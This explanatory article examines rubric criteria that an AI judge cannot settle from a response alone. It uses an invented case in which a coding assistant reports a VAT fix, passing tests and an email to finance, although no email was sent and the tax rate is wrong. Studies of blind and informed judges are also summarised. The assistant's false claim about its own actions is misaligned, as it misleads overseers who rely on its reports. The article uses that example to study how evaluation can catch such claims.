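# Rubric criteria that an AI judge cannot verify from the response alone

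## What a judge sees and what a criterion asks

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a piece of work. Developers of language models borrowed rubrics from education to grade answers that no simple test can mark right or wrong, such as medical advice, a research summary, or the message an assistant writes after finishing a job. An expert or a model writes the rubric. A second language model, the judge, grades the answer on each criterion, and these grades add up to a score. Developers use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, as the reward in training.

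Some criteria depend on facts that the response does not contain, such as whether a figure is right, whether code runs, or whether an assistant did what it claims to have done. A judge that sees only the response cannot check these facts, but its instructions usually require a pass or a fail anyway.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, stand in a stated relation to one another, form separate units, and can each be checked independently and repeatably. It describes the smallest kind of criterion as a yes-or-no proposition, where the judge decides "whether" and not "how much". The benchmark *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests systems that write long research reports, has 2,593 criteria, about 26 for each task, so it is easy to overlook one that nobody could check by reading the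 report.

The following invented example includes all the difficulties. A user asks a coding assistant to fix the value-added tax (VAT) calculation in an invoicing program and to let the finance team know. The assistant replies, "I corrected the VAT calculation in invoice.py, which now uses Ireland's standard rate of 21%. All 42 tests pass. I have emailed the finance team." A judge grades this reply on six equally weighted criteria.

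| Criterion | In fact | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The reply is under 150 words | Holds | Counting the words (there are 25) |
| C2. The reply says plainly what the assistant changed | Holds | Reading the reply |
| C3. The code passes the test suite | Holds | A run of the tests |
| C4. The assistant emailed the finance team | Fails: no email went out | The record of sent mail |
| C5. The VAT rate is correct | Fails: the rate is 23% | Irish tax law |
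| C6. The reply follows the most recent guidance | No answer as worded | Nothing, until somebody names the guidance and a date |

C3 and C5 are consistent. Tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to test for, and none of these 42 compares the rate with the law. Section 46 of the Law Reform Commission's revised *Value-Added Tax Consolidation Act 2010*, which includes amendments in force from July 2026, sets the standard rate at 23 per cent.

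A judge that believes whatever it reads would pass the reply on all six criteria. With correct verdicts, the reply would earn three marks out of six, or four if given the benefit of the doubt on C6. A reader who sees just the score of six out of six can't tell that the judge could check only two of the criteria, C1 and C2.

### The judge's inputs

The judge's verdict on a response y to a task x under a criterion c is J(x, y, c), which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, similarly write the score on a criterion as a function of these three inputs, then multiply it by the criterion's weight before adding up the scores.

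*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes a step further and defines each criterion as a function that takes the prompt and the response and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion. This definition concerns whether the criterion is actually met, not only what the judge decides, so it assumes that the prompt and the response are enough to settle the matter. That assumption holds for C1 and C2, but C3, C4 and C5 also depend on information that the function doesn't take as input.

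Existing systems differ in how much information they give the judge. The judge prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) includes the task, one criterion and the response, asks for a short reason followed by PASS or FAIL, and tells the judge to go by "the actual answer rather than claims of compliance". This instruction is useful for C1, where a response might claim to be brief but run to 400 words. The judge cannot follow it for C4, because the response contains nothing on the subject except the claim. *Rubricon* (2026) gives its judge only the response and a single criterion, without the task. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about pictures, the judge receives the response and the criterion but not the picture, so it has to rely on the criterion's wording for what the picture shows.

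A rule for the people or models who write the rubrics is supposed to make such arrangements safe. Gunjal and colleagues ask that a judge be able to assess each item in isolation, without outside context or domain knowledge. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) give "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as an example of a bad criterion and "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa" as a good one. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) applies the strictest version of the rule, in which the judge decides from the rubric text and the response alone.

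The rule works by moving a fact into c. C5 breaks the rule, but its author could have followed it by writing the 23% into the item. C4 also breaks it, but its author could not have added the missing fact, because the rubric is written before the assistant has sent the email or failed to send it.

### Two situations with the same text

Suppose the assistant does the same job on two days. On Monday its call to the mail server succeeds. On Tuesday the call fails without an error message, and the assistant writes exactly the same reply. The task x and the response y are identical on both days, but C4 holds only on Monday.

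Call the outside fact w, here the state of the outgoing mail, with the value w₁ on Monday and w₂ on Tuesday. If T stands for the truth of the criterion, then

T(x, y, C4, w₁) = 1 and T(x, y, C4, w₂) = 0.

The verdict J(x, y, C4) does not depend on w, so a deterministic judge gives the same verdict on both days and is wrong on one of them. Language models usually answer with some randomness, but a judge that passes this text with probability p still does so on both days. It is right with probability p on Monday and 1 − p on Tuesday, which averages to one half for any p.

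The argument applies to better models too, because it does not depend on how well the judge reads. Repeating the judgment does not help either. *Rubricon* runs its judge three times on each pair of response and criterion to allow for variability, but three runs on Tuesday's reply would only make the verdict steadier, without adding any information about the mail server. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tie this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which no processing of a message can add information about its origin that the message did not carry. They call a judge blind when it lacks the material that the output had to respect, and informed when it has that material. They therefore require a sufficient judge to be shown enough to tell apart any two cases that deserve different verdicts.

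Real replies are seldom identical. An assistant whose email bounced may write something vaguer, or leave the email out, and a judge could learn to notice. When the wording varies with w, the text carries some information about w, and a blind judge can do better than chance. But the verdict then rests on how failures usually sound, which doesn't help the judge tell Monday from Tuesday, when the replies are identical. The more uniformly confident an assistant's replies are, the less there is to notice.

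C5 gives a similar pair of cases. The Irish statute also lowered the rate from 23 to 21 per cent from 1 September 2020 to 28 February 2021, and it provides that the rate to charge is the one in force when the tax falls due. The assistant's reply would have met C5 if it had been sent in January 2021 about that month's invoices, but the same reply fails C5 today.

C4 has a true answer that the judge doesn't know, but C6 has none, because "the most recent guidance" could mean the tax authority's, the company's own invoicing policy or a style guide for code, each as of an unspecified date. Even a judge that could look up any email or law would have to guess which one the criterion's author meant.

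### The judge's memory

The argument so far covers only the information in the judge's prompt. A language model also has world knowledge from its training, which Kumar and colleagues count as a second channel of evidence, though "a partial and unreliable one". On C5, the judge may recall from training that Ireland charges 23%.

Memory can help with an item only if it would have been different had the fact been different. If Irish law had set another rate, tax guides, news stories and accounting forums would have printed that rate, and a model trained on them would have learned it. Memory can therefore carry information about w when w is public and widely written about, and it is most useful when the fact doesn't change, as with Canada's capital. It can't help with the email. The judge's training ended before the assistant wrote its reply, nobody published the contents of the finance team's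 inbox, and the judge would remember the same things on Monday as on Tuesday. For C4, the judge has only a general impression of how often assistants do what they say.

The VAT rate falls somewhere in between. Revenue's *Historical VAT rates*, the Irish tax authority's table, lists a standard rate of 21% for most of the period from 1991 to 2011 and again for the six months from September 2020. Pages from those years that gave the rate as 21% were correct when written, and a model may well have read many of them, so even a competent judge could miss the error. From the verdict alone, a reader cannot tell whether the judge recalled the current rate, recalled an old one, or went along with the reply's confident tone.

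*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) groups the two difficulties under the term "closed-world limit". In both, the material given to the judge lacks evidence needed for the verdict, either because nobody recorded the state of an outside system or because the judge does not know a relevant fact. In the second case, according to the survey, the judge falls back on its prior beliefs and may also penalise correct answers that are new to it.

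### Counting the errors

A judge gives a false pass when it passes a criterion that the response fails. The trusting judge gives the VAT reply two false passes, on C4 and C5. Its pass on C3 is correct only by luck, since it would have passed C3 even if all 42 tests had crashed. One has to look at many replies to tell a lucky pass from a well-founded one.

If 100 replies each include a claim that an email was sent, and 80 of those claims are true, a judge that passes every reply is right 80% of the time even though it catches none of the 20 false claims. Balanced accuracy reveals this problem by averaging the share of true claims that the judge passes and the share of false claims that it fails. Here those shares are 80/80 and 0/20, so the balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as flipping a coin would score on average.

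A second judge passes 64 of the 80 true cases and fails 15 of the 20 false ones. It is right 79 times, one fewer than the judge that passes everything, so its plain accuracy is lower. Its balanced accuracy, the mean of 0.8 and 0.75, is 0.775.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, report the same reversal with real judges at Meta. In a set of 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule, one judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while its rival caught 57% and cleared 92%. The rival has the higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. The first judge also raised about twice as many false alarms, so it isn't better for every purpose. Collot and colleagues want to compare models, and they can show why balanced accuracy suits that purpose. A judge multiplies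 any true difference between two models by the share of bad responses it catches plus the share of good responses it passes, minus one. A judge that passes everything has a factor of 0, so an assistant that sends 80% of its promised emails and one that sends 40% both score 100%. A judge with a factor of 0.55 would show that 40-point gap as 22 points.

If true and false cases read alike, as the two identical replies do, a judge passes both with the same probability p. It then correctly passes a share p of the true cases and correctly fails a share 1 − p of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 however lenient or strict it is. In practice the texts differ a little, and the blind judges that Kumar and colleagues tested on one set of factual claims scored slightly above 0.5.

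Published false-pass figures don't all use the same denominator. The judge that passes everything has a false-pass rate of 20% if we count all its verdicts, and 100% if we count only the cases that should have failed. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) report shares of all verdicts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On medical questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the weaker judges they tried, wrongly passed 37.1% of criteria and wrongly failed 1.0%, so nearly all of its mistakes were false passes.

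"Wrongly" there means disagreeing with the majority vote of three stronger judges, which read the same prompts, responses and rubrics. That vote is a reasonable way to detect careless reading, but it would not work for C4, because all three stronger judges could accept the assistant's claim and pass the reply. Human graders who label the replies only by reading them could make the same mistake. To measure a judge's balanced accuracy on C4, somebody has to check the sent-mail folder for a sample of the replies and record what is there.

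## How to tell which criteria the text cannot settle

A criterion depends on outside facts if the same reply to the same task could deserve a pass in one situation and a fail in another, as with the email on Monday and Tuesday. An auditor can find such criteria before any reply exists by asking what evidence would settle a disagreement about each item in the rubric. This question has six possible answers.

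| What settles the item | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | A careful person with only the task and the reply could decide | C2, the reply says plainly what changed |
| Computing over the text | A program with only the task and the reply as input could decide | C1, the reply is under 150 words |
| A named document | The auditor can name the source and its date without guessing | C5, the VAT rate is correct |
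| Running something | Nobody knows until somebody executes the code | C3, the code passes the test suite |
| A trace or the environment state | The answer lies in a record of what the assistant did, or in what it left behind | C4, the assistant emailed the finance team |
| Nothing fixed | Two informed people could choose different evidence, and neither would be wrong | C6, the reply follows the most recent guidance |

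A criterion is text-decidable if a judge can settle it by reading the text or computing over it. It is externally dependent if the answer is in a document, a run, a trace or the environment state. A trace is the record of an agent's steps, including its tool calls and what they returned. The environment state is the condition of files, databases and mailboxes after the agent has finished. A criterion is unresolvable if nothing would settle it as worded.

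Two readers may disagree about what counts as "plainly" in C2. No log or statute would settle the matter, so C2 belongs under reading, even though the verdicts will vary a little.

C5 doesn't name a document, but anyone who knows that the company invoices in Ireland can tell that the relevant one is Irish VAT law as it stood when the tax fell due. You can separate items like C5 from items like C6 by completing the phrase "according to ... as of ...". If two careful people would fill the gaps differently, the item can't be resolved until its author chooses a source and date.

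Some items have several possible sources of evidence, which aren't always equally good. A fresh run settles C3, and so does a trace that shows the test results, provided the assistant did not edit the code afterwards. For C4 the trace can mislead, because Tuesday's failed call produced no error message for it to record. Only the sent-mail folder would show that nothing went out. So it helps to write the specific record next to each item, such as "sent-mail folder, after the run".

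### Counting letters

A judge can get a criterion wrong even when the response contains everything needed to check it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example. A user asks for a college with open enrolment and regional accreditation, forbids the words "DuPage" and "Dade", and wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times in the answer. Two replies ask for more details and name no college. Reply A contains 16 p's and reply B contains 13.

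Liu and Wang compared two grading systems on this pair. Each system wrote its own rubric, and both rubrics included the rule about the letter p. Rubric-ARM's judge reads the two replies side by side. It picked B in all six runs, three in each order. In one run it wrote that only B had enough p's, and in another, with the order swapped, that both fell short but B came closer. The judge in ReVeR, Liu and Wang's own system, can run Python. It counted the letters with a short program and picked A in all six runs. Liu and Wang chose this case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often judges that only read the replies miscount.

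The letter count is a borderline case, but the text can settle it. The number of p's in reply A depends only on the reply, so a more careful judge could have counted them correctly without any tool. Liu and Wang call a criterion mechanical if a program could compute its truth from the response alone, as with word counts, forbidden terms, valid formatting and arithmetic, and semantic if the judge has to reason about relevance or the quality of an argument. Neither label covers an item like C4. Neither more care nor a Python interpreter with access only to the reply would help with the email.

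A criterion is not externally dependent just because the judge needs a tool to check it. An auditor who assumed otherwise would group the letter count with the email and give the judge a code interpreter, which would fix only the letter count. Similarly, if the task contains the tests and the reply contains the whole program, running the tests requires no information outside the text. C3 is externally dependent because it concerns a repository that appears in neither the task nor the reply.

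### Words that hide an outside fact

A criterion that uses the word "correct" may or may not be checkable from the response alone. In another of Liu and Wang's cases, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years. One reply assumes 3% interest, compounded annually, and gets $336,960.71. ReVeR's rubric requires any calculation to be correct given the stated assumptions. A judge can check this from the reply alone, and the reply fails because those assumptions give $291,271.50. If the rubric had instead required a correct interest rate, the judge would have needed to know what savings accounts pay.

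"Accurate" works the same way. It means that the reply agrees with something, but the wording often leaves out what. If the user pasted an article into the task, the judge can check a summary's accuracy by reading it against the article. If the user asked an open question about medicine or tax, the judge has to compare the reply with facts outside the text.

A criterion that asks for "up-to-date" information specifies neither a source nor a date. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a demand for the "most up-to-date" information as an example of a criterion that nobody can verify unless the task specifies a source, a date or a saved snapshot. As with C5, the correct verdict can also change over time, so a stored response may fail a criterion that it met a year earlier.

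An AI judge cannot verify "No invented sources" from the response alone. It can see whether each reference has an author, a title and a year, but it needs a library catalogue or a search engine to check that the source exists, and the source itself to check that it supports the sentence that cites it. One invented source is enough for a fail, but a pass requires checking every reference, which could mean 40 lookups for a long research report. Even a failed search doesn't prove that a source was invented, since catalogues have gaps.

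Verbs of completed action, such as "emailed", "tested", "saved" and "consulted", are another sign. Replacing "did" with "says it did" helps to check them. A judge can decide "The assistant says it emailed the finance team" from the text alone, and the VAT reply meets it. The reply does not meet C4, so the verb in C4 refers to something outside the text.

Models that write rubrics can produce such items by design. Liu and Wang instruct ReVeR's rubric writer to make basic factual correctness a strict requirement where a falsehood would ruin the answer, for instance when a recommended software library must exist. They also forbid it from putting the correct answer in the rubric unless the user supplied it. The ban is reasonable because a rubric should accept many different good responses. But together the two instructions produce items like C5, which require a true figure without giving it,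 and ReVeR's judge has no search engine, so it can't look the figure up.

### Splitting compound items

The criterion "Gives the correct rate" requires the reply to state a rate and that rate to be the one in force. A reader can see whether the reply states a rate, but whether it is the one in force depends on the law. A judge that finds a rate in the reply can easily pass the whole item after confirming only the first requirement.

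How much the text can settle depends on how the rubric item joins its parts. In the table below, A is a part the judge can decide from the text alone, and B is a part that depends on information outside the text.

| Form | What the text alone can settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A fail, when A is missing | The reply states a rate, and the rate is correct |
| A or B | A pass, when A is present | The reply admits it is unsure about entry fees, or the places it recommends are free |
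| If A, then B | A pass, when A is absent | If the reply makes claims about a college, they are accurate |

ReVeR's rubric for the college question contains two of these forms. One item requires the reply to name a college with both open enrolment and regional accreditation, and the judge failed both replies because neither named a college. Another requires any factual claims about the college's enrolment policy or accreditation to be accurate according to public information. The judge passed both replies on this item, presumably because they made no such claims. All four verdicts are sound, and the judge needed no outside facts to reach them.

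If a reply named a college, both items would depend on that college's actual admissions policy and accreditation, which Python cannot compute from the reply. An auditor who tested the rubric only on the two evasive replies would wrongly conclude that every item can be checked from the text alone. It is safer to classify each item by considering the most informative reply it might have to grade.

One item in the human experts' own rubric for the same question requires the reply to state explicitly that the college has an open enrolment policy. A judge can check this from the text alone for every reply, but a reply could recommend a highly selective university, falsely claim that it admits everyone, and pass.

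The same risk arises when an auditor splits "gives the correct rate" into "states a rate" and "the stated rate is the one in force". If the two criteria carry equal weight, the VAT reply earns half the marks for a wrong rate. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list rewards for merely asserting an attribute, such as "fast Wi-Fi", as a sign that a model can game the rubric. Most of the weight should therefore stay on the second criterion, which depends on outside information. Keeping the first still lets a developer see whether a reply gave a wrong rate or none at all. Aich and colleagues also allow separate items where one is a precondition of the other, as with "valid JSON" and "has required keys", so they would not count this pair as duplicates.

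### Unseen state and unknown facts

An auditor who knows that an item depends on something outside the text can then ask whether anybody has already written the answer down. This helps separate the two kinds of missing evidence that You and colleagues group under the closed-world limit. Unseen external state includes workspace files, database records, screen contents, live web pages and the results of running code. Facts that the judge does not know include whether a dosage matches current prescribing information, whether a clinical recommendation follows updated guidelines, and whether a cited paper supports the statement attached to it. C3 and C4 concern unseen state, and C5 concerns a fact that the judge may not know.

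The distinction affects how one gets the evidence. To observe state, somebody has to reread the files, query the database or repeat the step before the state changes. If a colleague empties the sent-mail folder on Wednesday, C4 may become impossible to settle. A judge with access to documents, however, can still look up a statute next month.

It also affects what changing the judge does, since another model may do better or worse on C5 but has no more access to the evidence for C4. C5 should keep its label whichever model does the grading, so a few correct answers from the current judge don't make it text-decidable.

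### Criteria that lack grounding

Aich and colleagues provide the most detailed published rules for recognising such criteria. Their taxonomy, RIFT, lists nine ways a rubric can fail. They developed it from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. A language model proposed categories, and the experts revised them over four rounds.

One of the nine is "ungrounded verification". The label applies when a rubric requires a check that its author could have made feasible, but leaves out what the grader needs. The missing information may be the grounding (an answer key, acceptable variants, tolerances or decision rules) or the limits of the procedure (what to check, how much of it, and how to judge conflicting evidence).

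| Situation | What the rubric leaves out | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The task has a knowable answer, given fixed inputs | Expected answers, accepted variants, label mappings, tolerances or decision rules | Extraction, translation, mathematics, the result of a database query |
| The requirement reaches into the open world | What to check and how much, which sources or tools to use, how to resolve conflicts, and where a pass begins | All facts are true; the restaurants are open right now; nothing is plagiarised; the links work |
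| A measurement depends on a standard | The standard, or a workable substitute for it | "Exactly 20 pages", with no page format |

Aich and colleagues also explain when not to label a rubric ungrounded. If it omits a requirement altogether, they classify the defect as a missing criterion. If the main problem is a word such as "clear" or "professional" with nothing to anchor it, they classify the defect as subjective language. A rubric that gives representative examples of the expected content does not count as ungrounded.

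In their failing example, the task is to compute the totals of 30 invoices, and the rubric awards ten points if "Totals are correct". In their passing example, the task is to extract email addresses from a text. That rubric lists the addresses, specifies which variants to accept, awards a point for each correct address and deducts one for each missing address.

The category overlaps only partly with external dependence. If the user has pasted in the 30 invoices, a program can add them up, so the totals are text-decidable even though the rubric is ungrounded. Conversely, C3 specifies a procedure, the test suite, and a clear threshold for a pass, so it looks well grounded by these rules, but a judge that can't run the tests still can't settle it. An auditor who relies on RIFT alone should also ask whether the judge will have access to whatever the item refers to.

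### Can a model find these items?

Aich and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise the defects. They took 60 human-written rubrics, half for professional office tasks and half for command-line work, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 add defects to them. For the ungrounded version, the model rewrote half the criteria in each rubric. It removed reference values, expected answers, named sources, formulas, tolerances, time limits and procedures, but kept the requirement that the grader check the facts. They introduced seven other defects in similar ways, some by simply deleting or merging items. This produced 480 defective rubrics to compare with the 60 clean ones.

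They then showed each rubric and its task to Claude Opus 4.8 and asked it to name one of the eight defects or answer "none". It chose correctly 56.7% of the time overall, but it identified none of the 60 ungrounded rubrics and only 18% of the clean ones. Its most common diagnosis was that a rubric graded the wrong objective. It gave this diagnosis for all 60 rubrics that had this defect, but only a third of such diagnoses were right, which implies roughly 120 mistaken ones.

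The 0 out of 60 result is narrow because Opus had to choose a single label for a whole rubric in which half the items were still sound. It may have noticed that figures were missing but chosen a different label for the problem. The result suggests that a general request to look for faults in a rubric is a poor way to find ungrounded items, but it doesn't show how well Opus would do if given one item and asked what evidence would settle it.

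A statistical classifier did better, identifying the defect in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Aich and colleagues gave it 17 numerical signals, including how many simulated experts thought the criteria essential, how relevant the criteria were to the task, and how many criteria there were. Its two main confusions were between ungrounded verification and subjective language, and between rubrics that had the wrong objective and those that were too rigid. When Aich and colleagues merged the labels within each pair, accuracy rose to 89.4%.

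Removing the grounding barely changed the signals. The largest effect was 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 2.83 for rubrics rewritten to reward superficial features. This makes sense because C5 is as relevant and essential without the 23% as with it. The classifier worked only by comparing each damaged rubric with its clean original, which an auditor checking a suspect rubric doesn't have.

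Human auditors can also confuse criteria that lack grounding with criteria that are subjectively worded, since "accurate" and "clear" both look like vague praise. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving two graders all the evidence they ask for. If the graders would then agree, the criterion lacked grounding, but if they would still disagree, as they might over "engaging", its wording is subjective.

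A model created all of these defects artificially by removing details from sound criteria, one kind of defect at a time, so any missing reference had once existed. In practice, rubric authors may never have had a reference, and their items may be vague, compound and ungrounded all at once. The experiment doesn't show how common such items are in real rubrics or how well anyone would find them there.

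### What a filtered benchmark measures

Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria that people had written for published benchmarks before building RuVerBench, which tests how well judges decide single criteria on long research reports and on the work of coding agents. Most of the criteria were directly verifiable, and the main problem was those that lacked a fixed reference.

Peng and colleagues count a criterion as verifiable if people can reproducibly answer it yes or no from the task context and the output alone. They removed criteria that failed this test, depended on missing external information, called for a subjective preference or bundled several independent conditions. They dropped about 6% of the source criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable.

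This figure mixes ambiguity with missing evidence and comes from benchmarks whose criteria people had already validated, so it doesn't measure the usual share of externally dependent items. A rubric that a model writes in seconds for a new task could well contain more. Criteria in research benchmarks also often include the expected fact, which lets a judge decide them from the text alone, as in the earlier example of Canada's capital.

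Annotators labeled the 2,458 cases in the finished benchmark using only the supplied material. For a research report, this was the question and the report; for a coding agent, it was the whole trace, which averages about 49,000 tokens. Annotators were told not to assume any action or result that the material did not show, and to flag an item if the evidence did not permit a reproducible decision. Even after the filtering, two independent groups of annotators disagreed on nearly 10% of the labels, so disagreement between readers is only a weak sign that a criterion depends on information outside the text.

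The best judges on this benchmark reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on coding agents (GPT-5.4). These scores measure how reliably a judge finds and interprets evidence in the material it is given, which is difficult in a trace that long. If the trace shows a failed call to the mail server, the coding score gives some indication of whether a judge would notice it.

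The scores don't measure how a judge handles criteria that the supplied material can't settle, because Peng and colleagues removed those criteria. For research reports, the judge is instructed to decide whether the report covers the criterion's content. If a criterion contained the outdated 21% rate, a report that repeated it would pass, and the pass would count as correct. A judge could score 94.7% while accepting every uncheckable claim, since no item in the benchmark is designed to catch this.

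## What judges do when they cannot check

In everyday use, judges have to mark pass or fail on the kind of criteria that Peng and colleagues filtered out of their benchmark. A judge may answer from memory, pass the item because nothing in the reply looks wrong, take the reply's own claim as proof, or fail anything that the material it was given doesn't confirm.

One verdict seldom shows which of these happened, but an auditor can find out by changing one thing and grading the reply again.

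| Behaviour | Example | Change that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory | Fails C5 because it recalls a rate of 23% | Replace 21% with 23%, and the fail becomes a pass |
| Passing because nothing looks wrong | Passes the reply on "contains no errors" | Plant another plausible error, and the pass stays |
| Taking the claim as proof | Passes C4 | Delete the sentence about the email, and the pass becomes a fail |
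| Failing whatever is unconfirmed | Fails C4 even on Monday, when the email went out | Show the judge Monday's sent mail, and the fail becomes a pass |

Balanced accuracy can't distinguish a judge that passes everything from one that fails everything, because both score 0.5. An auditor needs to see how often the judge passes the false cases and how often it fails the true ones.

The same model may also be lenient on one kind of work and strict on another. Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of three leading judges and found that GPT-5.4 was strict with coding agents, often treating optional conditions as requirements, but accepted partial reasoning and near-matches in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps in coding work but was strict about facts and formatting in reports. All of these items were checkable, so the differences came from how the judges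 read the evidence.

### The same judge with and without the source

A user asked what it usually costs to add a second floor to a house. A question-answering system found three passages and replied that it could not work out a figure from them. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge this reply without the passages in three separate runs, and each time the judge found no error. When they added the passages, the same judge flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and possibly as much as $500.

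The reply would have been right if the passages had contained nothing about cost. It also avoids guessing, as a good system should when information is missing. The judge therefore had no reason to doubt the reply until it could read the passages.

Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on several public datasets. The blind and informed judges were the same model with the same instructions, but only the informed judge received the source. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose list prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17.

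On RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the errors, the judges had to quote the faulty text. The score is F1, or 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the quoted text that was faulty and recall R is the share of the faulty text that the judge quoted. On LLM-AggreFact, the judges decided whether each of 1,100 claims had support in a document.

| Test | Blind | Informed |
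|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, F1, range over three judges | 0.185–0.217 | 0.336–0.476 |
| LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy, range over three judges | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |

Opus 4.8, the strongest of the three judges, reached an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source reached 0.336. On LLM-AggreFact, the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it by almost 19 points.

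The blind judges often flagged correct text. On RAGTruth they flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that contained no errors, compared with 25–57% for the informed judges. On a set of news summaries, blind Gemini caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences and caught slightly fewer of the faulty ones, so the article helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

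This pattern is consistent with a judge that fails claims it cannot confirm, and a further test supports that reading. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source for a different question, which confirmed nothing in the answer. Its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, whereas the right source reduced them to 7.5.

The instructions probably contributed to the false alarms. They listed the kinds of error to look for, and when Gemini read an answer three times, an error counted even if Gemini reported it in only one reading. A judge that has to list errors may well find more of them than one that only has to pass or fail a reply, so we can't infer from these false-alarm rates how often a blind judge would fail a reply on C4.

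Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the source helps most with errors that a judge can't detect from the text alone. Before scoring, they sorted 49 categories of error by where a judge would find the evidence. The source raised recall by 0.21 on average for categories with evidence entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 0.10 for those with evidence entirely in the text. The pattern weakened when they left out two sets of translations from English, for which the source made the judge worse. It still supports sorting criteria before choosing evidence for them, because an extra document may only distract a judge from an item it could settle by reading the text.

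This work warrants caution. All three authors work for Hosho, a company in the field. They wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the numerical threshold they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm when the predictions were written.

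Some results also depend on the scoring method. When a small model matched the judges' complaints to the errors in a larger RAGTruth sample, the informed judge found 514 of 562 errors and the blind judge found 366. The informed judge's advantage disappeared under a stricter rule that only compared quotations. The figures in the table don't have this problem because they use RAGTruth's own scoring method and LLM-AggreFact's human labels.

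Giving the judge the source did not always help much. Balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on one set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. In these cases, the judge seems to have made little use of the evidence it had.

### What a stronger judge can remember

On LLM-AggreFact, the three judges' blind scores lay within 0.022 of one another despite the large difference in price. This counts against the idea that a strong enough judge already knows the facts and needs no evidence. But three models can't establish a ceiling, and the test gave the judges little chance to use what they already knew. Its labels record whether a particular document supports a claim. A claim can be true without support in that document, and general knowledge doesn't tell a judge what an unseen document contains.

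Judges relying on memory do much better on well-known facts. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each pair had one right answer and one wrong one, and the judges had no reference material. A model had rewritten the wrong answers to sound certain and the right ones to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, did so 92.4% and 92.8% of the time.

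So the objection holds for facts that are public, stable and widely discussed. Even for these facts, 99.0% is a generous estimate of how well a judge would do with a rubric. These judges knew that one answer in each pair was right, while a judge grading a single reply has no second answer to compare it with. TruthfulQA's questions have also been public for years, so the judges may have seen them in training.

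The objection doesn't hold for facts that change, such as the VAT rate, or for private ones, such as whether the email went out.

Memory can also make a judge fail correct answers. On one set of questions, a blind judge's balanced accuracy rose by 0.145 when the user's question was removed, though Kumar and colleagues had expected it to fall. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and mark the reply against that. This is uncertain because the instructions differed a little between the two conditions. If the explanation is right, a judge that recalls an old VAT rate could fail a reply that gives the new one.

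Before relying on a judge's memory for an item like C5, an auditor can test it on three replies that are identical except that one gives the current rate, one an old rate and one a rate Ireland has never charged. A judge that has learned the current rate will pass only the first. The auditor should repeat the test when the law changes, because the judge's memory won't change with it.

### Why prohibitions pass by default

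A judge has to find the VAT rate in the reply to pass it on "The reply states the VAT rate", but it can pass the reply on "The reply contains no errors" simply because it found none. On the second criterion, a judge that misses an error therefore gives the same verdict as one that has checked every figure and found them all correct.

Suppose that a reply contains k errors and that the judge notices each one with probability d, independently of the others. If the judge passes the reply whenever it notices no error, the reply passes with probability

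(1 − d)ᵏ.

When the evidence lies outside the text and the judge remembers nothing useful, d can be close to zero, and almost every reply passes.

An older experiment gives an idea of how low d can be. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) started with answers that people had rated highly, most of them about Korean culture. A person planted a false statement in each one, and all three reviewers confirmed the error in the 54 answers that were kept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, each mentioned the error in 9 of the 54. In 34 answers the change was a single word or so, and GPT-4o caught one of these while Claude caught none. In the 7 answers where the change affected a whole paragraph, GPT-4o caught 4 and Claude caught 6.

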